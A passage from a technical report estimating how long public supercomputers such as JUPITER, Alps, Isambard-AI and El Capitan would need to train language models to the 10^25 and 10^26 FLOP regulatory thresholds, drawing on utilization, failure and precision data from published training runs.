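Those speeds come from the longest uninterrupted stretch of each stage, and the average over all logged hours is lower. The three stages processed 2.01 trillion tokens in 734 hours, or 371 tokens per second per accelerator. That is equivalent to 169 teraFLOP/s, only 17% of peak. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to job startup, saving and loading checkpoints, and stalls before failures. The 734 hours were split into 101 jobs that lasted about seven hours on average, and each new job had to load the model again. A full checkpoint is about 1.2 terabytes.

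The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters and 1,024 accelerators, had far less trouble. It ran at 27% to 30% of peak, and its average over all logged hours was only a few percent below its steady speed. A run near the thresholds will be more like the larger model's, since it needs thousands of accelerators for months.

A project also uses many accelerator-hours outside its main runs, so a team that requests only enough for those runs will run short. During the Apertus 1.5 project, CSCS allocated 9 million accelerator-hours, but the logged training runs of both models used about 2 million. The 2 million excludes post-training, evaluation, experiments and the time when reserved accelerators sat idle.

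The second campaign also brought the 70-billion-parameter model closer to the European threshold, because later training by the same developer counts toward the same model. The logged stages, including those for handling long texts, added about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to the original 6.74 × 10^24, for a total of about 7.9 × 10^24 before any post-training. Another campaign or two of this size could take a publicly funded model past 10^25 FLOP without any single run coming close.

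### Results from other public machines

No other public machine has such a complete record, but several shorter or smaller runs help to show whether Alps is typical.

For JUPITER, the closest comparison is *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), a set of small reference language models for comparing training methods. The project's training runs on JUPITER and its prototype, JEDI, used hundreds of accelerators and reached 320 to 395 teraFLOP/s per accelerator, or 32% to 40% of peak. Its runs on Leonardo in Italy and JUWELS Booster in Germany, which use Nvidia's older A100, reached 157 to 201 teraFLOP/s. Those speeds are lower, but they are 50% to 64% of the A100's peak of 312 teraFLOP/s. A slower chip spends less of its time waiting for data, because the network has longer to deliver it while the chip computes. All these figures include attention, which is a larger share of the computation in small models.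 The rule of thumb omits attention, so it would give lower percentages.

Models that process images or weather data can reach a much lower share of peak speed. *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026) describes models trained on JUPITER to analyse images of brain tissue. They used 315,973 accelerator-hours to perform 9.42 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about 83 teraFLOP/s per accelerator, or 8% of peak. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take 34 million accelerator-hours. An atmospheric model in *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026) sustained about 230 teraFLOP/s on each of 16 JUPITER accelerators, which would be 23% of the 16-bit peak.

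The best explanation for the 8% comes from *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy*, in which Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) emulated training on Alps, JUPITER, Leonardo and LUMI, a Finnish machine with AMD chips. Their benchmark sends real messages over the network but replaces the arithmetic with pauses whose length comes from the chips' datasheets. It can't measure MFU, but it shows how much speed a job keeps as it grows.

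The share depends on how the software divides the work. In plain data parallelism, every chip holds a full copy of the model, and all the chips combine their results after each batch. With a large vision model, this method lost 10% to 30% of its efficiency each time the number of chips doubled, and in some cases efficiency fell below 50% at 64 chips. The brain-tissue project trained the same family of vision models with the same method on 64 to 256 chips, so communication probably accounts for much of its low speed.

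Large language models need more elaborate methods that split the model itself across chips. These methods kept 80% to 95% of their efficiency on most machines and about 75% in some cases on JUPITER, where the largest jobs were spread over 17 or 18 of its 25 network groups. Multiplying the 32% to 40% from the smaller JUPITER runs by 75% gives 24% to 30% for a very large run. This is a rough estimate because the smaller runs already include some communication losses. Raffi and colleagues also found that Alps and JUPITER were about equally fast at the same number of chips, which is a good reason to apply the Apertus results to JUPITER.

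The emulation overestimates computing speed because it assumes that chips run as fast as their datasheets allow. On one LUMI node, real training software took about 2.5 times as long as the emulated version, so it can't have reached much more than 40% of peak, even without having to use the network between nodes.

Frontier, an American machine that uses AMD's MI250X, has only older results. *Democratizing AI* (2025) lists two: 28% of peak on up to 2,048 MI250Xs for a family of scientific language models, and 32% on 1,024 for a trillion-parameter model. Both come from scaling studies, which time a small number of updates when everything is working, so they don't measure what Frontier would average over three months.

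| Run | Accelerators | Share of 16-bit peak | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B, Alps | up to 4,096 GH200s | 31% | production, about 3 months |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, Alps | 2,048 GH200s | 20–33%, or 17% with lost time | production, 734 hours |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, Alps | 1,024 GH200s | 27–30% | production, 220 hours |
| Small language models, JUPITER and JEDI | hundreds of GH200s | 32–40% | research runs |
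| Brain-tissue models, JUPITER | 64–256 GH200s | 8% | production, 316,000 accelerator-hours |
| Atmospheric model, JUPITER | 16 GH200s | 23% | short test |
| Trillion-parameter model, Frontier | 1,024 MI250Xs | 32% | short test |

### How companies compare

Llama 3 is the usual industrial benchmark. Meta reported in 2024 that the largest version, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, reached an MFU of 38% to 43% on 8,192 to 16,384 H100s. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days, but the run still made progress more than 90% of the time. Meta therefore reached a higher MFU than the Swiss team, with up to four times as many chips.

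Part of that difference comes from a power limit. CSCS caps each GH200 on Alps at 660 watts, including the central processor, and Xu and colleagues point out that the chip can't reach its nominal peak at that power. The rest presumably comes from engineering effort and from Meta not having to share its machine.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for practitioners, recommends aiming for an MFU above 40% and looking for problems if it falls below 30%. By that standard, Apertus 70B was just acceptable. The handbook also says that scattering a job's nodes at random across a 512-GPU cluster can make the job two to three times slower. But Raffi and colleagues measured this on several supercomputers and found that placement made little difference as long as the job ran alone.

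Companies don't always reach 40% either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection, gives an MFU of 21% in steady pre-training and 18% when the warm-up after restarts is included. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, and Reflection trained it on Nvidia's B300, whose 16-bit peak is 2,250 teraFLOP/s. At 21%, each B300 still did about 470 teraFLOP/s of useful work, 1.5 times as much as a GH200 in the Apertus run. Because a low MFU on a new chip can still mean a fast run, an MFU from one generation of chips shouldn't be applied to another without a correction.

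Pre-training figures also leave out reinforcement learning, which counts toward the thresholds. For that stage, Reflection's system had up to 1,920 GPUs for training and up to 8,576 for running the model while it attempted practice tasks. Half of the attempts finished within about 12 minutes, but in roughly one of every five training steps, at least one attempt had taken more than six hours. Thousands of chips would have sat idle if every step had waited for its slowest attempt, so Reflection continued training while unfinished attempts kept running. A team without such software would get far less computation from the same accelerator-hours.

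New hardware also causes delays. In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, Lockwood (2026) draws on experience as a designer of Microsoft's AI clusters to describe previously unseen failures that specialists had to debug around the clock. In a sample of about two dozen recent production runs, Lockwood found that developers seemed to prefer runs of hours or days to runs of weeks or months. Developers can shorten runs by using more chips at once, but a public project limited to 4,096 accelerators has to keep a run going for about five months to reach even 10^25 FLOP.

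### Why mixtures of experts are less efficient

A mixture of experts does less arithmetic per token than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, but the chips still have to store and move all the parameters. In the cost model that Raffi and colleagues use, if a layer has E experts and each token uses k of them, the arithmetic grows with k and the memory traffic for parameters grows with E.

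Suppose a group of chips processes 8,192 tokens at once, and each token goes to 8 of 256 experts. On average, an expert receives 8,192 × 8 / 256 = 256 tokens. The chips load that expert's parameters from memory and use them for 256 tokens, while a dense layer would use its parameters for all 8,192. When each expert processes fewer tokens, the chips spend more of their time waiting for memory.

The experts also sit on different chips, so each layer has to send tokens across the network to the right expert and bring the results back. In the emulated runs, this kind of training generally spent 30% to 50% of its time on communication. On JUPITER, it was noticeably more efficient inside 3 network groups than across 17. Raffi and colleagues suspect that the many simultaneous exchanges interfere with each other.

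At Beam's 21%, 10^25 FLOP would take 13.4 million H100-hours, compared with 9.4 million at 30%. A public project that trains a mixture of experts should therefore expect to reach a given threshold later than one that trains a dense model on the same machine. The mixture of experts may still be the better choice, because it can be more capable for the same amount of compute.

### What 8-bit and 4-bit training gain in practice

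Published MFU figures for 8-bit runs are calculated from different peak speeds. *ATTUNE* (2026), a study of AI agents that tune training software, divides by the peak for the format the run used. For Nvidia's B200, that peak is 2,250 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit and 4,500 in 8-bit. On this measure, an 8-bit run with an MFU of 20% is as fast as a 16-bit run with an MFU of 40%. Reflection instead used the 16-bit peak for Beam.

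The real gain from 8-bit training is smaller than the nominal doubling because only part of the work speeds up. Developers usually keep sensitive steps in higher precision, and the network doesn't get faster because the chip does. If f is the share of time that goes to calculations that run twice as fast in 8-bit, the whole run speeds up by this factor:

S = 1 / (1 − f/2)

With f at 60%, S is 1.43, a 43% speedup. Published measurements include both larger and smaller gains. Microsoft researchers reported in 2023 that their 8-bit software trained a 175-billion-parameter model on H100s 75% faster than standard 16-bit software. In 2024, Intel researchers measured a gain of up to 34% on Intel's own accelerators. Gains of 34% to 75% would reduce the reference 9.4 million accelerator-hours to between 7 million and 5.4 million. Doubling the speed would reduce them to 4.7 million.

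DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, combined 8-bit training with a mixture of experts. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million hours of pre-training on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, for 14.8 trillion tokens and 37 billion active parameters:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) / (2.664 × 10^6 × 3,600) ≈ 343 × 10^12 FLOP/s

This is 35% of the 16-bit peak and 17% of the 8-bit peak. So a very skilled team using 8-bit arithmetic was only slightly faster per chip than the Swiss team was with a dense model. The slowdown from using a mixture of experts seems to have offset most of the gain from 8-bit arithmetic, though the published figures don't separate the two effects.

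Four-bit training can't help on JUPITER, Alps or Isambard-AI, because the H100 generation has no hardware for 4-bit floating-point arithmetic. Newer chips such as the B200 and B300 have it. By the same reasoning as above, if 60% of a 16-bit run's time goes to calculations that are four times as fast in 4-bit, the whole run becomes 1.82 times as fast, whereas announcements that quote 4-bit speeds imply a factor of four.

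### Is 30% fair for a public machine?

For a dense language model on a few thousand H100-class accelerators, 30% of peak speed is a fair estimate while the run is working. Apertus 70B reached 31% at full scale, and the rough estimate for a very large run on JUPITER is 24% to 30%. A range of 20% to 40% is also reasonable. The slowest stage of Apertus 1.5 and the steady speed of Beam match the 20% figure. Llama 3 and the best of the small runs on JUPITER match the 40% figure, but neither of the large Apertus runs reached it.

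However, 30% is too high as an average over a whole campaign. If a project keeps its accelerators reserved throughout, the 9.4 million productive hours needed for 10^25 FLOP become about 11 million reserved hours at 84% availability, 14 million at 65%, and 16 million at the average rate of the large Apertus 1.5 model. A team that is new to a machine, or that wants to train a mixture of experts in 16-bit, should plan with 20% and also allow for lost time.

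## How long would JUPITER, Alps and Isambard-AI need?

With every accelerator busy and no interruptions, JUPITER would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 16 days, Alps in about 36 and Isambard-AI in about 72. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 160, 360 and 720 days. However, one project is unlikely to get a whole machine for weeks. The largest AI jobs with known sizes on JUPITER and Alps each used up to 4,096 accelerators. With that many, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 95 days on any of the three machines.

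### Three machines with the same chip

All three machines do their AI work on GH200s, so the differences in training time come almost entirely from the number of chips.

| | JUPITER | Alps | Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner or operator | EuroHPC JU owns it, the Jülich Supercomputing Centre runs it | Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), part of ETH Zurich | University of Bristol, for the UK government |
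| Opened | September 2025 | September 2024 | July 2025 |
| GH200s | about 24,000 | 10,752 | 5,448 |
| Network | InfiniBand NDR200 | Slingshot-11 | Slingshot-11 |
| TOP500 rank, November 2026 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| LINPACK speed (exaFLOP/s) | 1.000 | 0.435 | 0.216 |

JUPITER opened on 5 September 2025, according to AFP's *Europe bets on supercomputer to catch up in AI race* (2025). EuroHPC JU paid half of the cost, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia each paid a quarter, according to insideHPC's *Ceremony Marks Launch of the Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER* (2025). Isambard-AI opened to its first regular users in August 2025, a month after its launch, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*.

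TOP500's *JUPITER Booster* lists JUPITER in fifth place in November 2026. IT-Online reported Alps in tenth place in June, and TOP500 (2026) found no change in the top ten since then. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) gives Isambard-AI's new rank as 15th. The blog survey *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* places the three machines fourth, eighth and eleventh a year earlier. They dropped because other machines overtook them, and none has become slower.

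The chips perform similarly on LINPACK. JUPITER averages 42.5 teraFLOP/s per superchip, and Alps averages 40 if the test used every chip. Lockwood puts Isambard-AI at 43, based on a run on 1,260 of its 1,362 nodes. The networks are similar too. Each node on the three machines has four superchips and four network links of 200 gigabits per second, one per superchip. This fits with Raffi and colleagues' finding that Alps and JUPITER are about equally fast with the same number of chips.

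The count of 24,000 superchips for JUPITER is rounded. TOP500 counts 204 cores per GH200 (72 in the central processor and 132 in the GPU), so the 4,801,344 cores in its entry correspond to 23,536 superchips. At that count, 10^25 FLOP takes 16.6 days instead of 16.3. According to slides from the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, JUPITER will also have a separate section of about 1,300 nodes with ordinary processors. These nodes have no accelerators, so they would add very little to a training run. Isambard-AI's 5,448 superchips include 168 in a separate, smaller type of cabinet. A run using only the main cabinets would take two days longer.

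### Time on the whole machine

The times below, in days, are the accelerator-hours needed at each utilization divided by the number of chips. They do not allow for failures or queues.

| Machine | 10^25 at 20% | 10^25 at 30% | 10^25 at 40% | 10^26 at 20% | 10^26 at 30% | 10^26 at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 24 | 16 | 12 | 244 | 163 | 122 |
| Alps | 54 | 36 | 27 | 544 | 363 | 272 |
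| Isambard-AI | 107 | 72 | 54 | 1,074 | 716 | 537 |

A run to 10^25 FLOP would use about 4.5% of JUPITER's yearly capacity, 10% of Alps's and 20% of Isambard-AI's. For 10^26 FLOP, the shares are 45%, 99% and 196%. A model at the American threshold of 10^26 would therefore need all of Alps for about a year, or all of Isambard-AI for nearly two years. Since training runs rarely last more than a few months, JUPITER is the only one of the three on which a 10^26 run is worth considering.

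Utilization on a whole machine could be close to the assumed 30% or somewhat lower. The Apertus run reached 31% on 4,096 superchips, and in the same team's scaling test, efficiency fell by about 3% each time the number of chips doubled. If that continued, utilization would be about 30% on all of Alps and 29% on all of JUPITER. The rougher estimate based on Raffi and colleagues' emulation was 24% to 30% for a very large run on JUPITER, which would then need 16 to 20 days to reach 10^25 FLOP.

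But the scaling can't continue indefinitely, because the chips have to split a batch of limited size. Apertus used batches of 16.8 million tokens, or about 4,100 tokens per chip at full scale. Spread over 24,000 chips, the same batch would leave each with 700 tokens, too few to keep it busy. Keeping the work per chip the same would take a batch of about 98 million tokens. Beyond a certain size, though, the model learns less per token from a larger batch. A team using all of JUPITER might therefore reach 10^25 FLOP on schedule but with a worse model than a team that took longer on fewer chips, even though both would have used the same number of operations under the law.

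Eight-bit training could shorten all these times. With the gains of 34% to 75% that other developers have measured, JUPITER would need 9 to 12 days for 10^25 FLOP and 93 to 121 days for 10^26. Isambard-AI would still need more than a year for 10^26.

### Why failures hurt the largest machine most

The number of failures before a run reaches a threshold depends on the accelerator-hours it needs, which are the same on every machine here. Meta's Llama 3 run had a failure about every three hours on 16,384 chips, or one per 49,000 accelerator-hours. At that rate, a run to 10^25 FLOP would have about 190 failures, whether it took 16 days on JUPITER or 72 on Isambard-AI.

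The time lost is also about the same, but it is a larger share of a short run. If each failure stops the run for half an hour, 190 failures add four days, extending JUPITER's run from 16 days to 20 and Isambard-AI's from 72 to 76. JUPITER also loses more accelerator-hours, because each half-hour stop leaves 24,000 chips idle.

Failures could easily be more frequent. The Swiss team had one every few hours on only 4,096 superchips. If "few" means three to six, a run on all of JUPITER with the same failure rate per superchip would fail every 30 to 60 minutes. With half an hour lost each time, failures would add 8 to 16 days, which at worst doubles the total. A team would then do better to fix the faults first, save checkpoints more often or use part of the machine.

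Three weeks is a more realistic estimate than 16 days for a run on all of JUPITER, and four to five weeks wouldn't be surprising for a first attempt. Alps and Isambard-AI would lose proportionally less time to failures, but their longer runs would be more likely to be disrupted by maintenance and other projects' deadlines.

### With half or a sixth of the machine

A sixth of JUPITER is about 4,000 superchips, close to the size of the largest AI job reported there. A sixth of Alps is 1,792 superchips, and a sixth of Isambard-AI is 908.

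| Share of the machine | Threshold | JUPITER | Alps | Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 10^25 | 33 days | 73 days | 143 days |
| A sixth | 10^25 | 98 days | 218 days | 430 days |
| Half | 10^26 | 325 days | 2.0 years | 3.9 years |
| A sixth | 10^26 | 2.7 years | 6.0 years | 11.8 years |

These times assume the reference rate and no interruptions. They would be 50% longer at 20% utilization and 25% shorter at 40%.

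Reaching 10^25 FLOP on a sixth of JUPITER would still take three months, a normal length for a project. A sixth of Isambard-AI would need 14 months, by which time the model would probably be out of date. To finish in 95 days, a British project would need 4,096 superchips, which is 75% of Isambard-AI, compared with 38% of Alps or 17% of JUPITER.

None of these shares would reach 10^26 FLOP in a normal project. Half of JUPITER comes closest, at 325 days with no downtime or 382 days at 85% availability.

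### Could JUPITER train a 100-billion-parameter model in a week?

An estimate from Jülich is that JUPITER could train a language model with 100 billion parameters in about a week. That sounds faster than the 16 days above, but the time depends on how much text the model trains on. In seven days at the reference rate, the whole machine performs

24,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.3 × 604,800 ≈ 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP

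The rule of thumb then gives the number of tokens:

D = 4.3 × 10^24 / (6 × 10^11) ≈ 7.2 trillion

The estimate ranges from 4.8 trillion tokens a week at 20% utilization to 9.6 trillion at 40%. The Apertus run gives a figure near the middle of that range. Its 70-billion-parameter model processed 723 tokens per second on each superchip, so a model with 100 billion parameters should process about 506. On 24,000 superchips, that comes to 7.3 trillion tokens a week.

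The Jülich estimate is therefore consistent with the reference rate if the data set has about 7 trillion tokens, which is a reasonable amount. In 2022, a DeepMind team estimated that training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a fixed amount of compute. For a 100-billion-parameter model, that is 2 trillion tokens, which JUPITER could process in two days. Developers now usually train on many more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Training the 100-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, as many as Apertus used, would take JUPITER 15 days.

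The one-week model would have used 43% of the compute at the European threshold. With 15 trillion training tokens, it would end up just below the threshold. The one-week estimate is for the whole machine, and the same training would take six weeks on a sixth of it.

### The largest AI jobs so far

The largest reported AI job on JUPITER trained CytoNet, a model for analysing the fine structure of the brain. The Jülich Brain Atlas project produced the model, according to NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like*. The training reportedly used 4,096 superchips for just under five days, or at most 492,000 accelerator-hours.

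If every chip had run at its 16-bit peak for the whole five days, CytoNet's training would have used 1.75 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of the European threshold. Even at the 8-bit peak, which no real training run sustains, it would have reached only about a third. At 30% of the 16-bit peak, it would have used 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The true number is probably lower, since other brain-tissue models on JUPITER reached only 8% of peak. At 8%, CytoNet would have used about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP and needed to train for about 70 times as long to reach the threshold.

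The job still shows that a research project can get a sixth of JUPITER for several days in a row, but a run to 10^25 FLOP would need that share for about three months.

JUPITER also has language-model projects. NVIDIA names one of them, TrustLLM, in which the Jülich centre and partners from research, industry and the media are training models for European languages. The small reference models in *Open-sci-ref-0.02* used hundreds of superchips, far fewer than CytoNet used.

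Alps has come much closer to 10^25 FLOP. Training the larger Apertus model had taken about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of its second campaign. The remaining 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP would take about 2 million accelerator-hours at the reference rate, which is just under eight days on all of Alps or 40 days on the 2,048 superchips the team used for the second campaign. At that campaign's average speed, 17% of peak, the same 2,048 superchips would need about 70 days.

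There is less evidence for Isambard-AI. The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* reports that researchers there have built language models that support Welsh, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish, but it doesn't give the models' sizes. It also reports around 1,000 projects in the first year. The machine has about 48 million accelerator-hours a year, so the average project had at most about 48,000. At the reference rate that is 5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.5% of the European threshold. The largest project could have used much more than the average, but one that reached 10^25 FLOP would have used nearly 200 times the average and left a fifth less for everyone else.

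JUPITER and Isambard-AI have both run single jobs on nearly all of their chips, but those were LINPACK tests. Isambard-AI's used 5,040 superchips and lasted 58 minutes, according to Lockwood. The length of JUPITER's follows from the size of the problem in its TOP500 entry, a system of N = 22.5 million equations. Solving it takes about two-thirds of N³ operations:

(2/3) × (2.25 × 10^7)³ ≈ 7.6 × 10^21 FLOP

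At 10^18 FLOP/s, the test took a little over two hours. Training to 10^25 FLOP on the whole machine would take more than 180 times as long.

### Additions at Jülich and Bristol

The next additions at both sites are mostly for inference, which means running trained models. InsideHPC describes a planned module at Jülich that will work as a cloud platform for these models. The University of Bristol is preparing inference services and a data facility called BRAID.

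Inference hardware could still do a little of the computation that counts toward a threshold. A team could generate the practice answers for reinforcement learning on an inference module and train on them with the main machine. But generating answers is only part of one late stage of training, so this wouldn't change the times above by much.

### Britain's wider expansion

Britain's larger plans are for the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the national programme that includes Isambard-AI and two machines in Cambridge, Dawn and Zenith. In 2025 the government committed to making AIRR twenty times as large by 2030. According to Salmon, more than £1 billion has been pledged for the expansion.

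A single machine twenty times the size of Isambard-AI, which made up most of AIRR in 2025, would have about 109,000 GH200s and could reach 10^25 FLOP in 3.6 days and 10^26 in 36 days. AIRR's expansion will instead be spread over several sites and a cloud service, and a training run normally needs its chips on one fast network.

The budget also looks small for the goal. Isambard-AI cost £225 million, so twenty of them would cost £4.5 billion at the same price. The plan has little more than £1 billion, so it depends on computing becoming about four times cheaper, on more funding, or on a generous measure of computing power. If the government compared the 4-bit speeds of newer chips with Isambard-AI's advertised 8-bit speed, a reported twentyfold increase could be about tenfold in the 16-bit arithmetic used here.

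**Zenith** is the first part of the expansion. The UK government's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* announced £36 million to increase AIRR's capacity in Cambridge sixfold by spring 2026. The new nodes entered early access in August, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*. Each has eight AMD MI355X accelerators.

The guide gives no total, but TOP500 lists a Cambridge machine with the same processors and accelerators. Its 156,672 cores correspond to 72 nodes, or 576 accelerators. The list doesn't name the machine, so it may not be Zenith, or may be only part of it. The MI355X has a dense BF16 peak of about 2,500 teraFLOP/s, two and a half times that of an H100, so 576 of them equal roughly 1,460 H100s. At 30% utilization, they would need about 270 days for 10^25 FLOP and more than seven years for 10^26. A machine this size is useful for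 many research projects but too small for a run near either threshold.

**The £750 million machine** is the largest item. The UK government announced it in June 2026 as a national AI supercomputer for 2030 but has not chosen a site. *Expression of Interest* (2026), a call for potential hosts from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), describes a first phase that should start in early 2028 with up to 10 megawatts of power. A second phase, in the 2029/30 financial year, would bring the total to 20 or 30 megawatts. By comparison, JUPITER drew 15.8 megawatts during its LINPACK test.

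DSIT doesn't say how many chips the machine will have, and its power is a poor guide to its training speed because much of it will be specialised inference hardware. Of the £750 million, £150 million will buy new types of inference chips and £250 million will buy further specialised hardware. The remaining £350 million has to cover conventional accelerators, the data centre and its infrastructure.

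Isambard-AI cost £225 million for 5,448 superchips and their data centre. At that price, £350 million would buy roughly 8,500 superchips, which would need about 46 days for 10^25 FLOP and 460 for 10^26. If the price of computing halves by the time DSIT orders the hardware, those times would fall to 23 and 230 days, and the training part of Britain's next large AI machine would still be slower than JUPITER is now.

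**The Edinburgh supercomputer** is a separate project outside AIRR. EPCC, the national supercomputing centre that will run it, expects the service to begin in the first quarter of 2028 and won't know the system's full details until it has chosen a supplier (EPCC, 2026). The building's frame was complete in September, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026). EPCC expects the machine to be the most powerful in the UK, but its planned uses are mainly simulations, such as aircraft design and weather. A machine can score higher than Isambard-AI on LINPACK and still train models more slowly, so the Edinburgh machine's training time will depend on how many accelerators EPCC orders and of which type.

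## How long would El Capitan and the AI machines ordered for US national laboratories need?

With every chip busy and no interruptions, El Capitan would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 9 days and 10^26 in about 87, roughly half the time JUPITER would take. But El Capitan does classified nuclear weapons work, so few people could train a language model on it. Lux, a new AI machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, would need about 39 days for 10^25 and 13 months for 10^26, and half of its time goes to paying partners and its manufacturer. Solstice, a planned machine with 100,000 chips, would need less than 2 days for 10^25 and 17 days for 10^26, but it has no announced completion date.

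### El Capitan and Tuolumne

El Capitan is at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It led the TOP500 ranking from November 2024 until June 2026, when LineShine overtook it. It is now second, with a LINPACK score of 1.809 exaFLOP/s.

El Capitan uses AMD's MI300A accelerator, which combines ordinary processor cores and a GPU in one package. Lockwood's *El Capitan* gives 44,544 of them, four in each of 11,136 nodes. The machine has since grown slightly. TOP500 now lists 11,340,000 cores, which is 45,000 chips at 252 cores per MI300A (24 in the processor and 228 in the GPU).

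Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X*, list the chip's 16-bit peak as 981 teraFLOP/s. It follows from the number of compute units in the GPU, the operations each performs per clock cycle, and the clock speed:

228 × 2,048 × 2.1 × 10^9 ≈ 981 × 10^12 FLOP/s

That is within 1% of the H100's 989, so the reference rate of 9.4 million accelerator-hours for 10^25 FLOP applies almost unchanged. The whole machine would train at

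45,000 × 981 × 10^12 × 0.3 ≈ 1.32 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or 13.2 exaFLOP/s

and reach 10^25 FLOP in 8.7 days. If El Capitan's chips failed as often as Meta's H100s did during the Llama 3 run, one would fail about every 65 minutes. With half an hour lost each time, 8.7 days would become almost 13, and the 87 days for 10^26 would become about 127.

Livermore also has Tuolumne, a smaller, unclassified machine of the same design. Its 1,161,216 cores in the November 2024 ranking correspond to 4,608 MI300As, about a tenth as many as El Capitan has. Using all of them, Tuolumne would need 85 days for 10^25 FLOP and 2.3 years for 10^26.

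### How fast the MI300A trains

An MFU of 30% may be optimistic for this chip. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran measured its speed at several levels, from single instructions to a whole training step, and it lost speed at each:

| What the chip was doing, in BF16 | Speed (teraFLOP/s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet peak | 981 | 100% |
| Single matrix instructions, repeated | 816 | 83% |
| Large matrix multiplications with AMD's software library | 590 | 60% |
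| Training a small language model | 226 | 23% |

The first loss occurs entirely because the clock runs slower than the datasheet's 2.1 GHz under heavy load. The values in the matrices also affect the speed. Multiplying zeros was up to 44.5% faster than multiplying random values, presumably because it takes less power. The practical ceiling is 590 teraFLOP/s, so a run at 30% MFU has to average half the speed of the best matrix multiplications, including the time it spends on other work.

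For the last row, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran trained a model with 1.48 billion parameters on a single chip. Each step processed 16,384 tokens and took 643 milliseconds, so the rule of thumb gives

6 × (1.48 × 10^9) × 16,384 / 0.643 ≈ 226 × 10^12 FLOP/s

A faster version of the attention step improved this by 8%, to about 25% of peak. The test is only a rough guide to a large run. A larger model uses larger matrices, which the chip multiplies more efficiently, but communication between chips slows a large run.

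Frontier at Oak Ridge is the best comparison for the effect of scale. It uses the MI250X, the predecessor of the MI300A. The largest test in *Democratizing AI* used 16,384 of these MI250X chips to train a model with 320 billion parameters and reached 22% of peak, or 1.38 exaFLOP/s. At that speed, 10^25 FLOP would take 84 days.

Frontier's 22% of peak probably doesn't carry over directly to El Capitan. In the small-model test, the MI300A was 1.94 times as fast as the MI250X, but its peak is 2.56 times as high, so it reached about three quarters of the older chip's share of peak. If the same were true at scale, El Capitan would reach about 17%.

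| MFU on all of El Capitan | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.6 days | 66 days |
| 30%, the reference case | 8.7 days | 87 days |
| 23%, as in the one-chip test | 11 days | 114 days |
| 17%, Frontier's largest test adjusted for the MI300A | 15 days | 154 days |

Even at a poor 17% utilization, El Capitan would be slightly faster than JUPITER at 30%, but it would need five months instead of three to reach 10^26 FLOP.

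Eight-bit arithmetic may not help much. It made large matrix multiplications on the MI300A about 1.8 times as fast, but the training step only 1.15 times as fast, because the software spent extra time converting numbers between formats. The 8-bit model's error was also up to 36% higher than the 16-bit model's. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran hadn't tuned the 8-bit method, and a specialist team could probably do better. Other developers have measured gains of 34% to 75%, but achieving them on El Capitan would require new engineering work.

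AMD's highest figure for the MI300A, 3,922 teraFLOP/s in 8-bit with sparsity, is even further from the speed the chip would reach in training. When Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran removed half the parameters from the main layers of an existing 8-billion-parameter model, without retraining it, its perplexity rose from 6.4 to 231. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among, so the model had become nearly useless. The pruned model also didn't run consistently faster.

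AMD chips can complete long training runs. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes training the language model ZAYA1 on 12 trillion tokens with MI300X chips, a version of the MI300A without the CPU cores. The developers had to write their own routines for several common operations and a system for recovering from faults. A team at Livermore could reuse some of that work, but it should expect months of preparation before a nine-day run.

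### Access to El Capitan

El Capitan's purpose is stockpile stewardship, the programme that certifies US nuclear weapons without test explosions, according to Supercomp's *El Capitan*. Digital Engineering's *AMD Powers Fast Supercomputer, El Capitan* reports that the Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories share the machine. All three belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the weapons.

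Outside scientists could use El Capitan briefly before it moved to classified work. *Using Exascale Computing to Explain the Delicate Balance of Nuclear Forces* (2025) describes one such project, in which physicists had the full machine for six hours and then continued on Tuolumne. Six hours of training at 30% MFU on the 10,752 nodes available at the time would have used 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 3% of the European threshold.

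A run to 10^25 FLOP would use only 2.4% of El Capitan's roughly 394 million accelerator-hours a year. A run to 10^26 would use 24%, and the three laboratories would have to give up or postpone about a quarter of a year's simulations. Either run would need staff with security clearances, and the laboratory would presumably have to review the finished model before it could leave the classified network. An NNSA project could get the time if the agency made it a priority. University groups could not get time on El Capitan, so the relevant figure for them is Tuolumne's 85 days, which assumes that nobody else uses Tuolumne during the run.

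### Converting the new machines' AI exaflops

The Department of Energy's newer machines are mostly for the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. The White House announced it in November 2025, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

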